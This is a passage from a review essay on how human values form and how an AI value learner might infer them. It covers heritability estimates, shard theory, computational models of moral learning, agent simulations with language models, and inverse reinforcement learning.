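$$h^2 = 2(r_{MZ} - r_{DZ})$$

Suppose researchers ask adult twins from the hill village how much they value obedience, and find a correlation of 0.50 for identical twins and 0.30 for fraternal twins. Heritability is then twice the difference, or 0.40. Shared surroundings account for another 0.10 of the variation, and the remaining 0.50 comes from experiences the twins don't share and from measurement error.

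Doubling the difference also doubles its error. If a study the size of the Israeli one of seven-year-olds (174 pairs) had equal numbers of each kind and found these correlations, its estimate of 0.40 would have a margin of error of about ±0.50. With 2,000 pairs of each kind, the margin would be about ±0.10.

The formula also assumes that identical twins do not have more similar surroundings than fraternal twins. If people treat identical twins more alike, and this alone raises their correlation from 0.45 to 0.50, the true heritability in the example is 0.30. Marriage between similar people has the opposite effect. Devout people often marry each other, so if genes influence devoutness, fraternal twins will share more than half of the relevant genetic variation and the formula will underestimate heritability.

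None of this explains why villagers value obedience more than city people do. If researchers repeated the study in the city, they might again find a heritability of 0.40, but an average obedience score of 3 compared with 5 in the village. Adding two points to everyone's score in the city would remove the gap without changing any correlation between twins. The gap could therefore come entirely from upbringing, even though genes account for 40% of the differences within each place.

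Miller also reports that the surroundings twins share, in which he includes their culture, usually have little effect. But twin studies can detect an influence only if it differs between the families in the study. If every family in the village teaches obedience, that teaching contributes nothing to *C*, though it may be the main reason the village values obedience so highly.

Knowing that a trait is heritable does not tell us how genes affect it either. A girl who inherits a strong dislike of being scolded may become obedient in the village but argumentative in the city, where her teacher scolds pupils who never speak up. Researchers would find that obedience was heritable in both places, though no gene was specifically for obedience. Turner gives a similar reply using mathematics, which our distant ancestors did not study. He suggests that mathematical skill is heritable because genes affect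 general features of how the brain learns.

The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, and one study found that the heritability of helpful behaviour rose between ages 2 and 7. Miller thinks shard theory implies the opposite, that heritability should fall as experience accumulates. But shard theory can accommodate a rise. A boy who finds company slightly more rewarding than his brother does will seek more of it, make more friends and get more practice at friendship, so a small inborn difference grows. His genes would then affect his values through his experiences.

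Miller also argues that genes build hearts and spines without first scanning a finished one, so they should be able to build complex motives too. This does not address the problem of location, because a heart forms in the same place in nearly every embryo, while people form the concept of death after birth from what they see and hear. Miller makes a stronger argument when he cites evidence that genes influence connections throughout the cortex. This makes it less likely that the cortex starts out as random as Pope and Turner assume, though Turner holds that concepts could be inaccessible to the genes even if the cortex did not learn everything from scratch.

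According to a reply in the discussion of *The heritability of human values*, describing the inborn reward circuitry might take thousands of lines of simplified computer code, while describing everything an adult wants might take millions or billions. The reply also cites the gap between the number of human genes, about 25,000, and the number of connections between brain cells, around 100 trillion. These numbers make it hard to believe that genes specify each desire separately, but they don't rule out a few dozen inborn motives. Miller's evidence also counts against any version of shard theory in which everyone starts with the same reward circuitry.

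### Deliberate thought and language

The baby in the juice example has tasted juice, but people also acquire values without direct experience. A girl from a Muslim or Jewish family may refuse pork all her life without ever having eaten it. Psychologists distinguish conscious knowledge of this kind from conditioning, in which rewards make something attractive whether or not the person knows why. They also distinguish attention that an object captures, perhaps because it was rewarding in the past, from attention that a person directs towards a goal. A man on a diet may reach for a juice box out of habit, then remember the diet and take water instead, and conditioning explains the first action better than the second.

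Pope and Turner can partly answer this, because their theory includes planning and a learned model of the world as well as conditioning. In their terms, the man has a health shard that competes with his juice shard and does not always win. They still need to explain how a few sentences from a doctor can create a motive strong enough to compete with one reinforced by years of sweet drinks. Perhaps the man has long found it rewarding to please people whose judgment he respects, and the new motive gets its strength from that. But then social reward shapes his values much more than the juice example suggests, and shard theory becomes harder to distinguish from Byrnes's account.

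Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, agrees with much of shard theory but gives language a larger role. He regards human values as mainly the product of a long social process in which people worked out how to live together in large groups. In his view, communities store the results in webs of associations between words. Children absorb these webs largely by learning to predict language, much as a language model learns from text, and their inborn drives connect the words to things they already care about. A child may learn which acts people call loyal, and that people admire those acts, years before she has to choose between loyalty and honesty.

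This explains how people can care about abstract things such as dignity or the honour of a nation, which no inborn circuit could plausibly detect. It also offers a reason why distant cultures resemble each other. If every large group has to deal with cheats and quarrels, most languages will develop words for honesty and fairness. The seven kinds of cooperative behaviour that Curry and his colleagues found in ethnographies are roughly what we would expect from Millidge's account.

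However, people can understand a word for a value without caring about the value, as when an atheist explains piety. American children likewise said that people should share equally years before they did so themselves. This is consistent with Millidge's view, which allows for inborn drives, but it suggests that the anchoring of values deserves as much attention as the language.

### How to tell the accounts apart

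The accounts make different predictions about what people in all cultures should have in common:

| Account | What should be similar everywhere | What should vary |
|---|---|---|
| Shard theory | Values that grow out of experiences nearly every child finds rewarding, such as food and a carer's company | Values that depend on what a community rewards |
| Sarma and Hay | Emotional drives that other mammals also have | The customs through which people satisfy those drives |
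| Byrnes | Sympathy, pride and shame | Whom people sympathise with and whose approval they want |
| Millidge | Ideas that help any large group to live together | Ideas that depend on a community's language and history |

Another survey showing that cultures share some values would not help to choose between these accounts, because they all predict a mixture of similarity and difference. Sarma and Hay suggest testing their own view more directly by having an AI infer the goals behind behaviour in large collections of videos, then comparing the results for people from different cultures and for other mammals. Finding the same few drives in all of them would support a common foundation. But nearly all mammals eat, flee from danger and protect their young, so this finding would not by itself show that people's views on obedience or religion rest on the same foundation.

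Studies of children adopted into another culture could separate the effects of ancestry from those of upbringing. If the children grow up with the average values of their new community, that would be evidence that inherited differences explain little of the gap between the two cultures. But shard theory, Byrnes and Millidge would all predict this result.

To distinguish those three, researchers need cases in which reward, approval and language do not all occur together. The video experiment by House and colleagues is a start, since children followed an adult's advice about sharing without receiving any reward for it. This is easy to explain if children want approval or learn values through language. Shard theorists have to assume that the children had earlier been rewarded for doing as adults said, which is reasonable but hard to check.

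A better test would follow children in the same community from infancy, measuring how much they enjoy approval and how much they hear adults talk about right and wrong. Byrnes's account predicts that children who can recite every local norm but care little about praise will be less inclined to follow those norms when nobody is watching, because imagined approval will not reward them much either. If they follow the norms as faithfully as other children who have heard the same talk, language probably matters more than he thinks. The study would also need to account for genes, since parents who talk a lot about morality also pass on their temperament.

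A value learner could make some use of these ideas before that evidence exists. It could infer from the list of mammalian drives that the village girl probably cares about her family and dislikes being alone, as almost everyone does. To predict whether she will value obedience at twenty, it would do better to find out whom she admires and what they praise her for.

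## Computer models of how values form

A girl's values may depend on whom she admires, but to predict them, an AI also needs an estimate of how much they depend on that. Writing a computer model of value formation is a good test of whether anyone can formalise it, because the program won't run until somebody has chosen numbers for amounts that a verbal theory can leave vague.

*Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) models the whole process from watching adults to having one's own values. It deals with one part of morality, how people trade off the welfare of different people, including themselves.

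### Whose welfare counts

In the model, a purely selfish person cares only about *R*<sub>i</sub>(*s*), the welfare that they themselves get from outcome *s*. Anyone else also takes other people's welfare into account:

$$U_i(s) = (1-\gamma_i)\,R_i(s) + \gamma_i \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_{ij}\,R_j(s)$$

Here *γ*<sub>i</sub> is how much weight person *i* gives to others in general, and *α*<sub>ij</sub> is how much *i* cares about person *j* in particular. Nobody could learn a separate *α* for everyone they might ever meet, so the model calculates it from a few principles:

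$$\alpha_{ij} = \varphi_{ij} + \sum_p w_i^p\, f^p(i,j)$$

*f*<sup>p</sup> is 1 if relationship *p* holds between the two people and 0 if it doesn't, and *w*<sup>p</sup> is the weight that person *i* gives to that relationship. The six principles are self, kin, in-group, all people, direct reciprocity (friends and others with a mutual bond) and indirect reciprocity (members of a wider cooperative community). The weights are positive and add up to one. The last term, *φ*<sub>ij</sub>, is any personal feeling that the principles don't explain, such as a baby's attachment to her mother.

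This leaves far less to learn. A village of 1,000 people has 999,000 values of *α*, one for each person's concern for each other person, but only 6,000 weights.

Imagine four adults, leaving out the weight on oneself and the two kinds of reciprocity to keep the sums short:

| | Kin | In-group | All people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village mother | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Village neighbour | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
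| City mother | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| City neighbour | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Each mother can give 10 units of food to her nephew or 20 units to a hungry stranger. All three principles cover the nephew, so both mothers value his welfare at 1.0. The village mother values the stranger's welfare at 0.1, so feeding the nephew is worth 10 to her and feeding the stranger is worth 2. The city mother values the stranger's welfare at 0.5, so both options are worth 10 to her.

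People don't always choose what they value most, so the model turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta U(a')}}$$

If *β* is zero, the person chooses at random, and if *β* is very large, the person always takes the better option. With *β* at 0.5, the village mother feeds her nephew 98% of the time and the city mother does so 50% of the time.

### Learning what others value

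A child sees only the choices and has to infer the weights from them. Suppose a girl starts out thinking a woman is equally likely to have the village mother's weights or the city mother's, then watches the woman feed her nephew instead of the stranger. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the village weights is 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.50), or 66%. If the woman makes the same choice three times, it is 88%.

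The model's learners also assume that the weights of a group's members are scattered around a group average, and they estimate that average at the same time. A girl who learns about one villager therefore also learns something about villagers she has never met. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this on a simulated society of 20 people in two groups. Learners saw up to 2,000 choices, mostly by their relatives and their own group. They soon estimated those people's weights well but remained unsure about the other group's.

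In the model, all people share the same principles and an inclination to give other people's welfare some weight, and each community supplies the actual weights. The paper compares this with theories of language in which all children have the same grammatical principles and learn the settings for their own language.

### Two children among different adults

Knowing what adults value doesn't oblige a child to agree with them. In the model, a learner *L* moves its own weights towards those of the people it cares about, which the paper calls external alignment. The learner chooses the weights that maximise

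$$U_{\text{ext}}(w_L) = -\sum_i \alpha_{Li} \sum_p \left(w_L^p - w_i^p\right)^2$$

This penalises every difference between the learner's weights and another person's, and the penalty is larger if the learner cares more about that person. The best choice is a weighted average:

$$w_L^p = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_{Li}\, w_i^p}{\sum_i \alpha_{Li}}$$

The process is circular because whom the learner cares about depends on its current weights. The learner has to repeat the calculation until the weights settle.

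Take a girl in the village and a boy in the city, each of whom knows only a mother and a neighbour. Each starts with an attachment of *φ* = 1 to the mother and no principles at all, so at first they simply adopt their mothers' weights. The girl then values her mother at 2 (1 for the attachment and 1 for the three principles) and her neighbour at 0.4. In the next round her weights are five-sixths her mother's and one-sixth her neighbour's. After a few more rounds, the children's weights stop changing:

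| | Kin | In-group | All people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village girl | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| City boy | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

If the girl and the boy later have to choose between 10 units of food for a neighbour and 20 for a stranger, the girl will favour the neighbour about three times in four and the boy will favour the stranger about nine times in ten, even though both learned by the same rule. They would also differ in how much they learn from outsiders, since the boy values a stranger at 0.55 and the girl at 0.10.

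In the paper's simulations, learners with a strong attachment to a caregiver adopted that person's weights almost unchanged, while weakly attached learners ended up with weights close to their group's average.

### A friend from outside

Averaging can't produce a value that nobody in the society holds. To explain where new values come from, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues add internal alignment, in which learners try to make their principles agree with their feelings:

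$$U_{\text{int}}(w_L) = -\sum_i \Big[\alpha_{Li} - \sum_p w_L^p\, f^p(L,i)\Big]^2$$

In each bracket, the first term is how much the learner actually cares about someone, and the second is how much the learner should care under the new principles.

Suppose the village girl becomes fond of a trader from the city, with *φ* = 1. She now values him at 1.10, but her principles account for only 0.10 of that. The only principle that covers him is the one about all people, so she has to give it more weight. If she knew only her mother, the neighbour and the trader, one round of internal alignment would raise that weight from 0.10 to 0.77. External alignment with her mother would then undo part of the change.

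Hatred has the opposite effect. A learner who starts out impartial and comes to hate one outsider gives less weight to all people and more to the in-group. A real person might resolve the conflict differently, by treating the trader as an exception or by growing colder towards him. The paper acknowledges both possibilities, but its simulations allow only the weights to change.

### What happens over generations

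To simulate history, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues let each generation of learners become the adults whom the next generation watches. The first generation cared mainly about kin and in-group. In each generation, a fixed share of people formed an attachment to someone besides their caregiver:

| Share forming a new attachment | Attachments to anyone at random | Attachments mostly to people they often meet |
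|---|---|---|
| 5% | Little change | Almost no change |
| 25% | Impartial principles dominate after three generations | Impartial principles overtake the others only after about ten generations |

The society also became impartial with random attachments and a share of 15%, but it took many generations. When the researchers switched off internal alignment, values hardly changed at any of these rates.

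Moral exemplars worked faster. When a quarter or three-quarters of the population came to admire one impartial person, the average weights shifted within a generation. The shift then stopped growing unless later generations also admired the exemplar, perhaps through stories. The paper adds that a demagogue could narrow people's concern in the same way.

In another simulation, an impartial society stayed impartial even though its members formed attachments mostly within their own groups. The paper calls this a "moral ratchet effect", because someone who already values everybody has no inconsistency to resolve when they befriend a member of their own group. But the simulation included only positive attachments. The same paper shows that hatred narrows an individual's concern, so a civil war would presumably make an impartial society less impartial. The effect is therefore a poor reason to expect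 moral progress.

### How much of this is about people?

These results follow from the model's assumptions, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues did not fit the model to any human data. They present the simulations as a first attempt and say their implementation is unlikely to be fully correct. The two simulated groups also started with similar values, so the simulations never show two cultures growing apart, though the equations allow it.

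In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018), Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues applied a related model to people's actual judgments about dilemmas for self-driving cars. They report that the model can infer a useful description of a person's or a group's values from limited data. This supports the idea that people's judgments reflect weights on a few abstract principles. It provides no evidence about how people acquired those weights, which would require observing children.

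The experiments on children's sharing are a better test, and the model fits them only in part. It separates what a child believes others value from what the child values, so it can represent children who know that they should share years before they do. But it does not explain why the change comes when it does, or why sharing that requires a sacrifice first becomes rarer. The model also has trouble explaining why the videos House and colleagues used, in which an adult spoke a few sentences, had a large effect on children's choices. A learner in the model should care much less about an adult on a screen than about a parent.

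For a value learner, the bigger gap is that the model takes welfare as given. It can represent how much a villager cares about strangers, but obedience, piety and independence would have to be represented through *R*, the measure of what is good for a person, and no simulated agent learns *R*. The paper leaves learning *R* for future work.

### Instincts on a simulated savanna

The attachments also come from outside the model, since the researchers set *φ* by hand. A project called aintelope starts with drives, in the hope that something like values will follow. A small group of volunteers began it in 2022 to put Steven Byrnes's theory of human social instincts into code. Gunnar Zarncke, who made the brief case for formalisation on LessWrong, is its managing director.

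The group planned four steps. It wanted to show that a fairly simple set of instincts can produce complex behaviour in a single agent, and to test whether agents with instincts learn much faster than those without. It would then put several agents in one world and show that a few instincts are enough for them to help each other. Ideally, the agents would behave as though they valued altruism or honesty.

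By August 2022 the group had a toy world, a simple reinforcement-learning agent and a list of more than 60 candidate instincts, taken from neuroscience and other sources. The group built on PettingZoo, a Python library for worlds with several agents, and kept its own code private because it thought sharing the work might be risky.

A status report from early 2024 describes a savanna environment, a way to give agents several instincts at once, and maps of where an agent expects reward. By then aintelope had also held hackathons, written a policy on hazardous information, registered as a non-profit company and obtained six months of funding for two members from the Foresight Institute. The report mentions experiments on faster learning and on alignment but gives no results. As of that report, the group had built tools for testing the idea but had not shown that instincts produce values or even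 speed up learning.

*Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, 2026) also tested equally simple agents, which get hungry and thirsty on a grid of 36 squares with two food and two water squares. Agents that gave most attention to their most pressing need survived 41% of the time. For agents that spread the same attention evenly over all their signals, the 95% interval for survival was 16% to 24%.

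In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), pairs of agents share a world in which either may have an accident that leaves it unable to move and dependent on its partner for food. An agent can learn how its own expressions correspond to its own condition, and use this to infer its partner's condition from the partner's expressions. The design then couples one agent's needs to the other's.

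This resembles the sympathy reward in Byrnes's theory, and of these experiments it comes closest to what aintelope hoped to show. But learning to feed a partner in one small world is much less than having a value. The coupling was also built into the design, so we can't learn from the experiment whether human brains contain one.

### Foragers played by language models

Other researchers have replaced simple agents with language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text and able to hold conversations and make plans. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) used them to play members of a prehistoric foraging society. The agents gather plants, hunt, talk, share, rob, fight and have children. They lose health over time and die when it runs out.

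Instructions in each agent's prompt assign it one of four moral types. Selfish agents care only about themselves, and kin-focused agents also care about their families. Reciprocal agents care about those who care about others in return, while universal agents care about everyone. Each run began with two agents of each type and lasted up to 80 steps. The researchers then counted the runs in which each type still had living members:

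| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, visible moral types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk before acting | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden moral types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation drives survival, and that universal morality does best when it is hard to judge other people's character. The second conclusion is plausible, since someone who helps everybody can't exclude an ally by mistake. They also report that universal agents lead when there is less time to talk, but their table shows reciprocal agents ahead in that setting. The remaining evidence comes from the setting with hidden types, where universal agents survived all four runs. If their chance of surviving each run were one half, the rate seen in the first setting, they would survive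 all four by luck one time in sixteen.

The result for selfish agents follows partly from how the researchers defined them. Selfish agents have children but give them no care, and newborns in the model usually need food from a parent to survive. Even so, selfish agents lasted in as many runs of the first setting as reciprocal agents did.

The simulation also does not model how values form. Children inherit their parents' type exactly, and nobody learns a value from anyone else, so only the number of living agents of each type changes. Zhou and colleagues' main check on individual behaviour was to test whether a second language model could identify an agent's type from its actions. It did so with 89% accuracy, which shows that the agents followed their instructions. The researchers checked whether the outcomes agreed with evolutionary theories, but did not compare them with measurements of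 real foragers such as the Hadza. They recommend treating the results as a source of hypotheses.

### Language models with Schwartz's values

Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, used human data. They told seven language models to imagine being a person who greatly values power, tradition or another of Schwartz's ten values, and gave them a short description of that value from Schwartz's work. The models then answered a 40-item version of the portrait questionnaire and five questionnaires about behaviour such as giving to charity, answering over five million questions in total.

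The researchers mixed the answers in different proportions to imitate a population. The most successful mixture matched the shares of people with each dominant value in human studies. Up to 53% of people have no dominant value, and the researchers represented them with a model given no value instruction.

The answers formed Schwartz's circle. The researchers compared the map of these answers with the human map, rotating and resizing one to fit the other. Scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. They also compared the correlations between values and behaviour with those in human studies. Agreement averaged over the five questionnaires was between 0.46 and 0.68, depending on the model. It was highest for a charity game and lowest for a scale of everyday helpfulness, on which one model showed no agreement.

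The prompts alone do not explain the circle. If each character had rated its own value high and the other nine equally low, an even mixture of the ten characters would show the same slight negative correlation between every pair of values, and no circle would appear. The rest of the pattern must come from what the models have learned about which values tend to go together in people, for example that someone who loves power tends to care little about equality.

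The models could have learned this from ordinary writing about people, from Schwartz's papers, or from copies of the questionnaires. Yehudai and colleagues say that matching human behaviour does not indicate what goes on inside the models. The researchers were also testing a way to steer models and simulate surveys, not a theory of how values arise.

Another of their comparisons matters more for value learning. Some models received a completed questionnaire instead of the description and had to infer the values from the answers. Average agreement with human data on behaviour fell from 0.59 to 0.42, and for three of the seven models it was below 0.20. Playing someone with a stated value is evidently easier for these models than inferring what a person values, which is what a value learner has to do.

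### Why matching a known pattern proves little

A simulation that reproduces something true about people may still do it in the wrong way. Suppose theories *A* and *B* describe different mechanisms, and *D* is a pattern in the data. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)}$$

If both mechanisms would produce the pattern, the last fraction is 1 and the data don't change our view of which is more likely. For example, older children resemble the adults around them. A program could reproduce this by having children copy their mothers, follow the majority, or align with everyone they care about. In an ordinary village the mothers and the majority agree, so all three versions would match the data.

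Adjustable numbers make the problem worse. Suppose the city mother moves to the village with her baby son, who grows up among ten neighbours. All ten have the village neighbour's weights, and he comes to see them as his own group. The theories now disagree about how much weight he will give to all people:

| Theory | Weight on all people |
|---|---|
| He copies his mother | 0.50 |
| He follows the majority | 0.10 |
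| External alignment, *φ* = 1 | 0.20 |
| External alignment, *φ* = 10 | 0.36 |

A researcher who measures the boy first and chooses *φ* afterwards can make external alignment fit any result from about 0.16 to just under 0.50. The simulated histories have the same weakness. The model predicts a moral revolution in three generations or almost no change, depending on how many attachments people form, so it could fit nearly any country in the World Values Survey.

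Language models have a further problem, because their training text is full of people praising generosity and condemning cheats, along with research on why cooperation is beneficial. When agents built on these models turn against a selfish neighbour, they may be repeating what people have written about selfishness. Leaving the theory out of the prompt doesn't help, because it is still in the training text. Zhou and colleagues reply, reasonably, that no prompt prescribed which type would win. But the outcome depends on thousands of decisions by agents whose training included stories about how people behave in similar situations.

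People who think, as Beren Millidge does, that children absorb values mainly through language might still find language models informative, because the models show that text alone contains enough information to reconstruct the circle. But a child hears a few people over many years and has a body and a family, while the models learned from the writings of millions of adults whose values had already formed. The models can show what those adults wrote, but they are not independent evidence of how a person's values develop from infancy to adulthood.

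### What to predict in advance

A convincing test would start with a model whose parameters were all set using data from one group of communities. The researchers would then go to a new community, record how the adults share and who looks after the children, and publish a forecast before testing any child. For the game in which children must give something up to share, the forecast should include the age at which sharing stops falling and how far it then rises. With the same parameters, the model should also forecast that when children give up nothing by sharing, they share more with age in much the same way everywhere.

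Children whose caregivers differ from their neighbours would be the most informative to study, for the reason given in the table. If *φ* was 1 in earlier communities, the model's forecast for the boy is a weight of 0.20, and a measured weight near 0.50 would be evidence against the model. The researchers would have to follow the same children for years.

An experiment could test internal alignment more directly. Researchers could randomly pair some children with a partner from another group for a school year, and later measure how all the children treat members of that group they have never met. Internal alignment predicts that children who become fond of their partners will also treat those strangers better. If they are kinder only to their partners, they have made an exception without changing their principles, which would be evidence against the model's explanation of moral change.

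The forecasts should also be more accurate than a simple rule, such as "by fourteen, children share as often as local adults do". If a complicated model does no better than this rule, its extra parts are not justified, even if its predictions are accurate.

For simulations with language models, the human data would have to be newer than the models' training text, and preferably come from a community about which little has been written. The researchers should also prompt the same language model to predict what the children will do without running a simulation. If that prediction is as accurate as the simulation's, the agents and their simulated world have added nothing to what the model had already learned from its training text.

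## Inferring a culture's values from behaviour

An AI that works mainly with adults might not need to know how their values formed. It could infer their values from what they do, and a theory of how values develop would be useful only if it made that inference faster or more accurate. Researchers already have methods for making this inference, so they can ask what such a theory would add.

### From behaviour back to reward

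Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a formal description of someone's situation, called a Markov decision process. It consists of states *s*, actions *a*, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*), and a discount factor *γ* that makes later reward count for less. A policy *π* is a rule for choosing actions in each state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program looks for the policy that earns the most reward:

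$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big]$$

In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner knows every part of the decision problem except the reward function, *R*. It observes somebody's policy and looks for an *R* that would make that policy the best one, or close to it.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the problem has no unique answer, because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything always works, since every policy is then equally good. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the problem in 2000, dealt with this by preferring reward functions under which the demonstrator beats every alternative by a clear margin. Most later methods assume instead that people choose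 better courses of action more often, but not always. If reward is a weighted sum of features *f* with weights *θ*, the learner improves its weights by following

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{people}}\Big[\sum_t f(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_t f(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

In words, if people share food more often than the model predicts, the learner raises the weight on sharing.

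Some ambiguity remains even with unlimited data. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a proof that behaviour never distinguishes *R* from

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

where *s*′ is the next state and *Φ* is any function of the state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general kinds of states and actions.

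Suppose a girl in the hill village carries water from the well through a gate to her house. She might get no reward for reaching the gate and 10 for bringing the water home. Or she might get 5 for each half of the walk and lose 5 if she turns back at the gate. (Here *Φ* is 5 at the gate and 0 elsewhere, with no discounting.) She walks home either way. But if somebody installs a tap in her house, the first reward function suggests that she will be glad of it, and the second that she will miss the walk.

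Observing people in different surroundings can help us infer their values. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that if the surroundings differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes, a learned reward function will transfer to new surroundings even if the learner has not fully identified it. This is an advantage of studying several cultures, but only if their people share a reward function, which a study of cultural differences cannot assume.

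### Learning to share onions

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, used inverse reinforcement learning to learn one value, altruism, from two groups. They recruited 300 American adults online, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. They expected the Latino participants to be more altruistic because earlier research had found Latino people to be more collectivistic.

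Participants played a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two chefs cook onion soup in adjoining kitchens. Each chef scores 10 points per soup, and a round lasts 60 seconds. In the first round, the onions were close to the stove in the participant's kitchen, while the other chef had to walk much further. The participant could put an onion on a bridge between the kitchens, which helped the other chef but took time away from cooking. Participants did not know that the other chef was a computer program, which asked for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed.

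Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup in the first round, and White participants shared 0.14. The standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21, so individuals within each group differed far more than the group averages did. Based on these figures, group membership accounts for only about 4% of the variation in sharing.

Part of the gap may also come from gender. Men shared more than women, and according to the supplement, that effect was twice the size of the one between the ethnic groups. Since 48% of the Latino participants were men, compared with 22% of the White participants, gender alone could have produced about half of the raw gap. Oliveira and colleagues report that the ethnic difference remained significant after they controlled for gender, age and politics. But they sorted the AI's training data by ethnicity and describe no such correction for those data, so the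 AI may have learned partly from the difference between men and women.

To train the AI, the researchers cut the first round into 2,958 short sequences, each beginning when a participant picked up an onion and ending when they put it in their own pot or on the bridge. Only 476 ended at the bridge. The learning program started with a guess at the reward function and trained an agent to maximise it. It then compared how often the agent and the humans visited each state of the game, adjusted the reward function to reduce the difference, and repeated the process. The reward function was a small neural network that took 18 numbers describing the game as input, such as the chef's position and whether the other chef had an onion.

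The researchers learned a separate reward function for each group. With the reward for having onions in one's own pot scaled to 1, the reward for the other chef having an onion was 0.27 for Latino participants and 0.08 for White participants. This more than threefold difference doesn't measure how much more one group cares about others, because reward has no natural unit and Latino participants shared only 1.7 times as many onions per soup.

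Oliveira and colleagues then tested whether the reward functions transferred. In six new kitchen layouts, the function learned from Latino participants still favoured sharing more than the other function did, without further training. In a harder test, an agent with a regular income decided at each step whether to keep its money or donate one unit to a poorer agent. The researchers replaced "the other chef has an onion" with "the other agent has the resource" by hand and kept the learned weights. The agent with the higher weight donated more often.

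The second test is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent that gets more reward when others have money will tend to give more away. The researchers did the hard part, which was recognising that onions and money are both resources. No humans played the donation game, so nobody knows whether Latino participants would have donated more. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite a study in which Maasai men in East Africa played a trust game differently when researchers presented it as a local form of gift-giving.

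Sharing in the game is also doubtful evidence of a lasting value. In the second round, participants moved to the worse kitchen, where half of them met a program that gave them onions. When they returned to the better kitchen, those who had received onions shared about twice as much as in the first round, while the others shared about the same as before. The change after a minute with a generous partner was therefore at least as large as the difference between the ethnic groups. Participants also received the same pay however many soups they made, so sharing lowered their score but not their pay.

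Rajesh Rao, one of the researchers, says in a University of Washington press release (2025) that the approach would scale with more data from more cultures. That may be true, but the study covered only two groups of adults in one country and one kind of behaviour. Oliveira and colleagues compare their AI to a child who absorbs a culture's values, but they gave it no information about how children do this. The experiment therefore shows that an AI can pick up a group difference without a developmental theory, but not whether such a theory would have helped.

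### Three explanations for an obedient girl

Oliveira's program assumed that players were fairly good at getting what they wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without such an assumption. They describe a person as a pair (*p*, *R*), where *R* is the reward function and *p* is a "planner", which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the result:

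$$p(R) = \pi$$

Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always some planner that would connect the two. Suppose the village girl obeys her father whenever he tells her to do something. Here are three explanations:

| How she chooses | Reward for obeying | Reward for disobeying | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationally: she takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Obeys |
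| She does the opposite of what she wants: she takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Obeys |
| She has no goals: she obeys whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Obeys |

An AI meant to help her would support her obedience if the first explanation were right and encourage her to rebel if the second were. If the third were right, nothing it did would matter to her. But all three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching her for longer can't show which is right. Asking her can't either, because her answer is another action. If she always does the opposite of what she wants, she will also give the answer she least wants to give.

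When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any program for one of these pairs has to contain enough information to reproduce the girl's behaviour, and each pair in the table adds very little to that. A realistic explanation would be longer. It might include that she wants to please her father, overestimates how angry he would be, and forgets half of what he tells her when she is tired.

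Even if an AI found the realistic explanation, reversing both the planner and the reward function would give an almost equally short explanation in which she wants the opposite of what she actually wants.

The argument about reversal holds for any reasonable programming language, though somebody could invent a strange one in which the right answer is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic explanations are longer, and support this with evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational, both between and within cultures.

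Armstrong and Mindermann accept the obvious objection that nobody would take the second row seriously. They conclude that people must share assumptions about each other that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" and think a value learner will need some too.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when people do not choose the way a method assumes, the method still returns a definite reward function, which may not be theirs. An AI using such a method could therefore misjudge people's values without any sign of failure.

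Similarly, a learned reward can reflect beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out, according to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities. If the model of the village contains no cliffs, an AI might conclude that a mother values obedience for its own sake when she is only trying to keep her son from falling. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the study of this ambiguity from rewards to an agent's whole model of the world.

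### What knowledge of childhood could add

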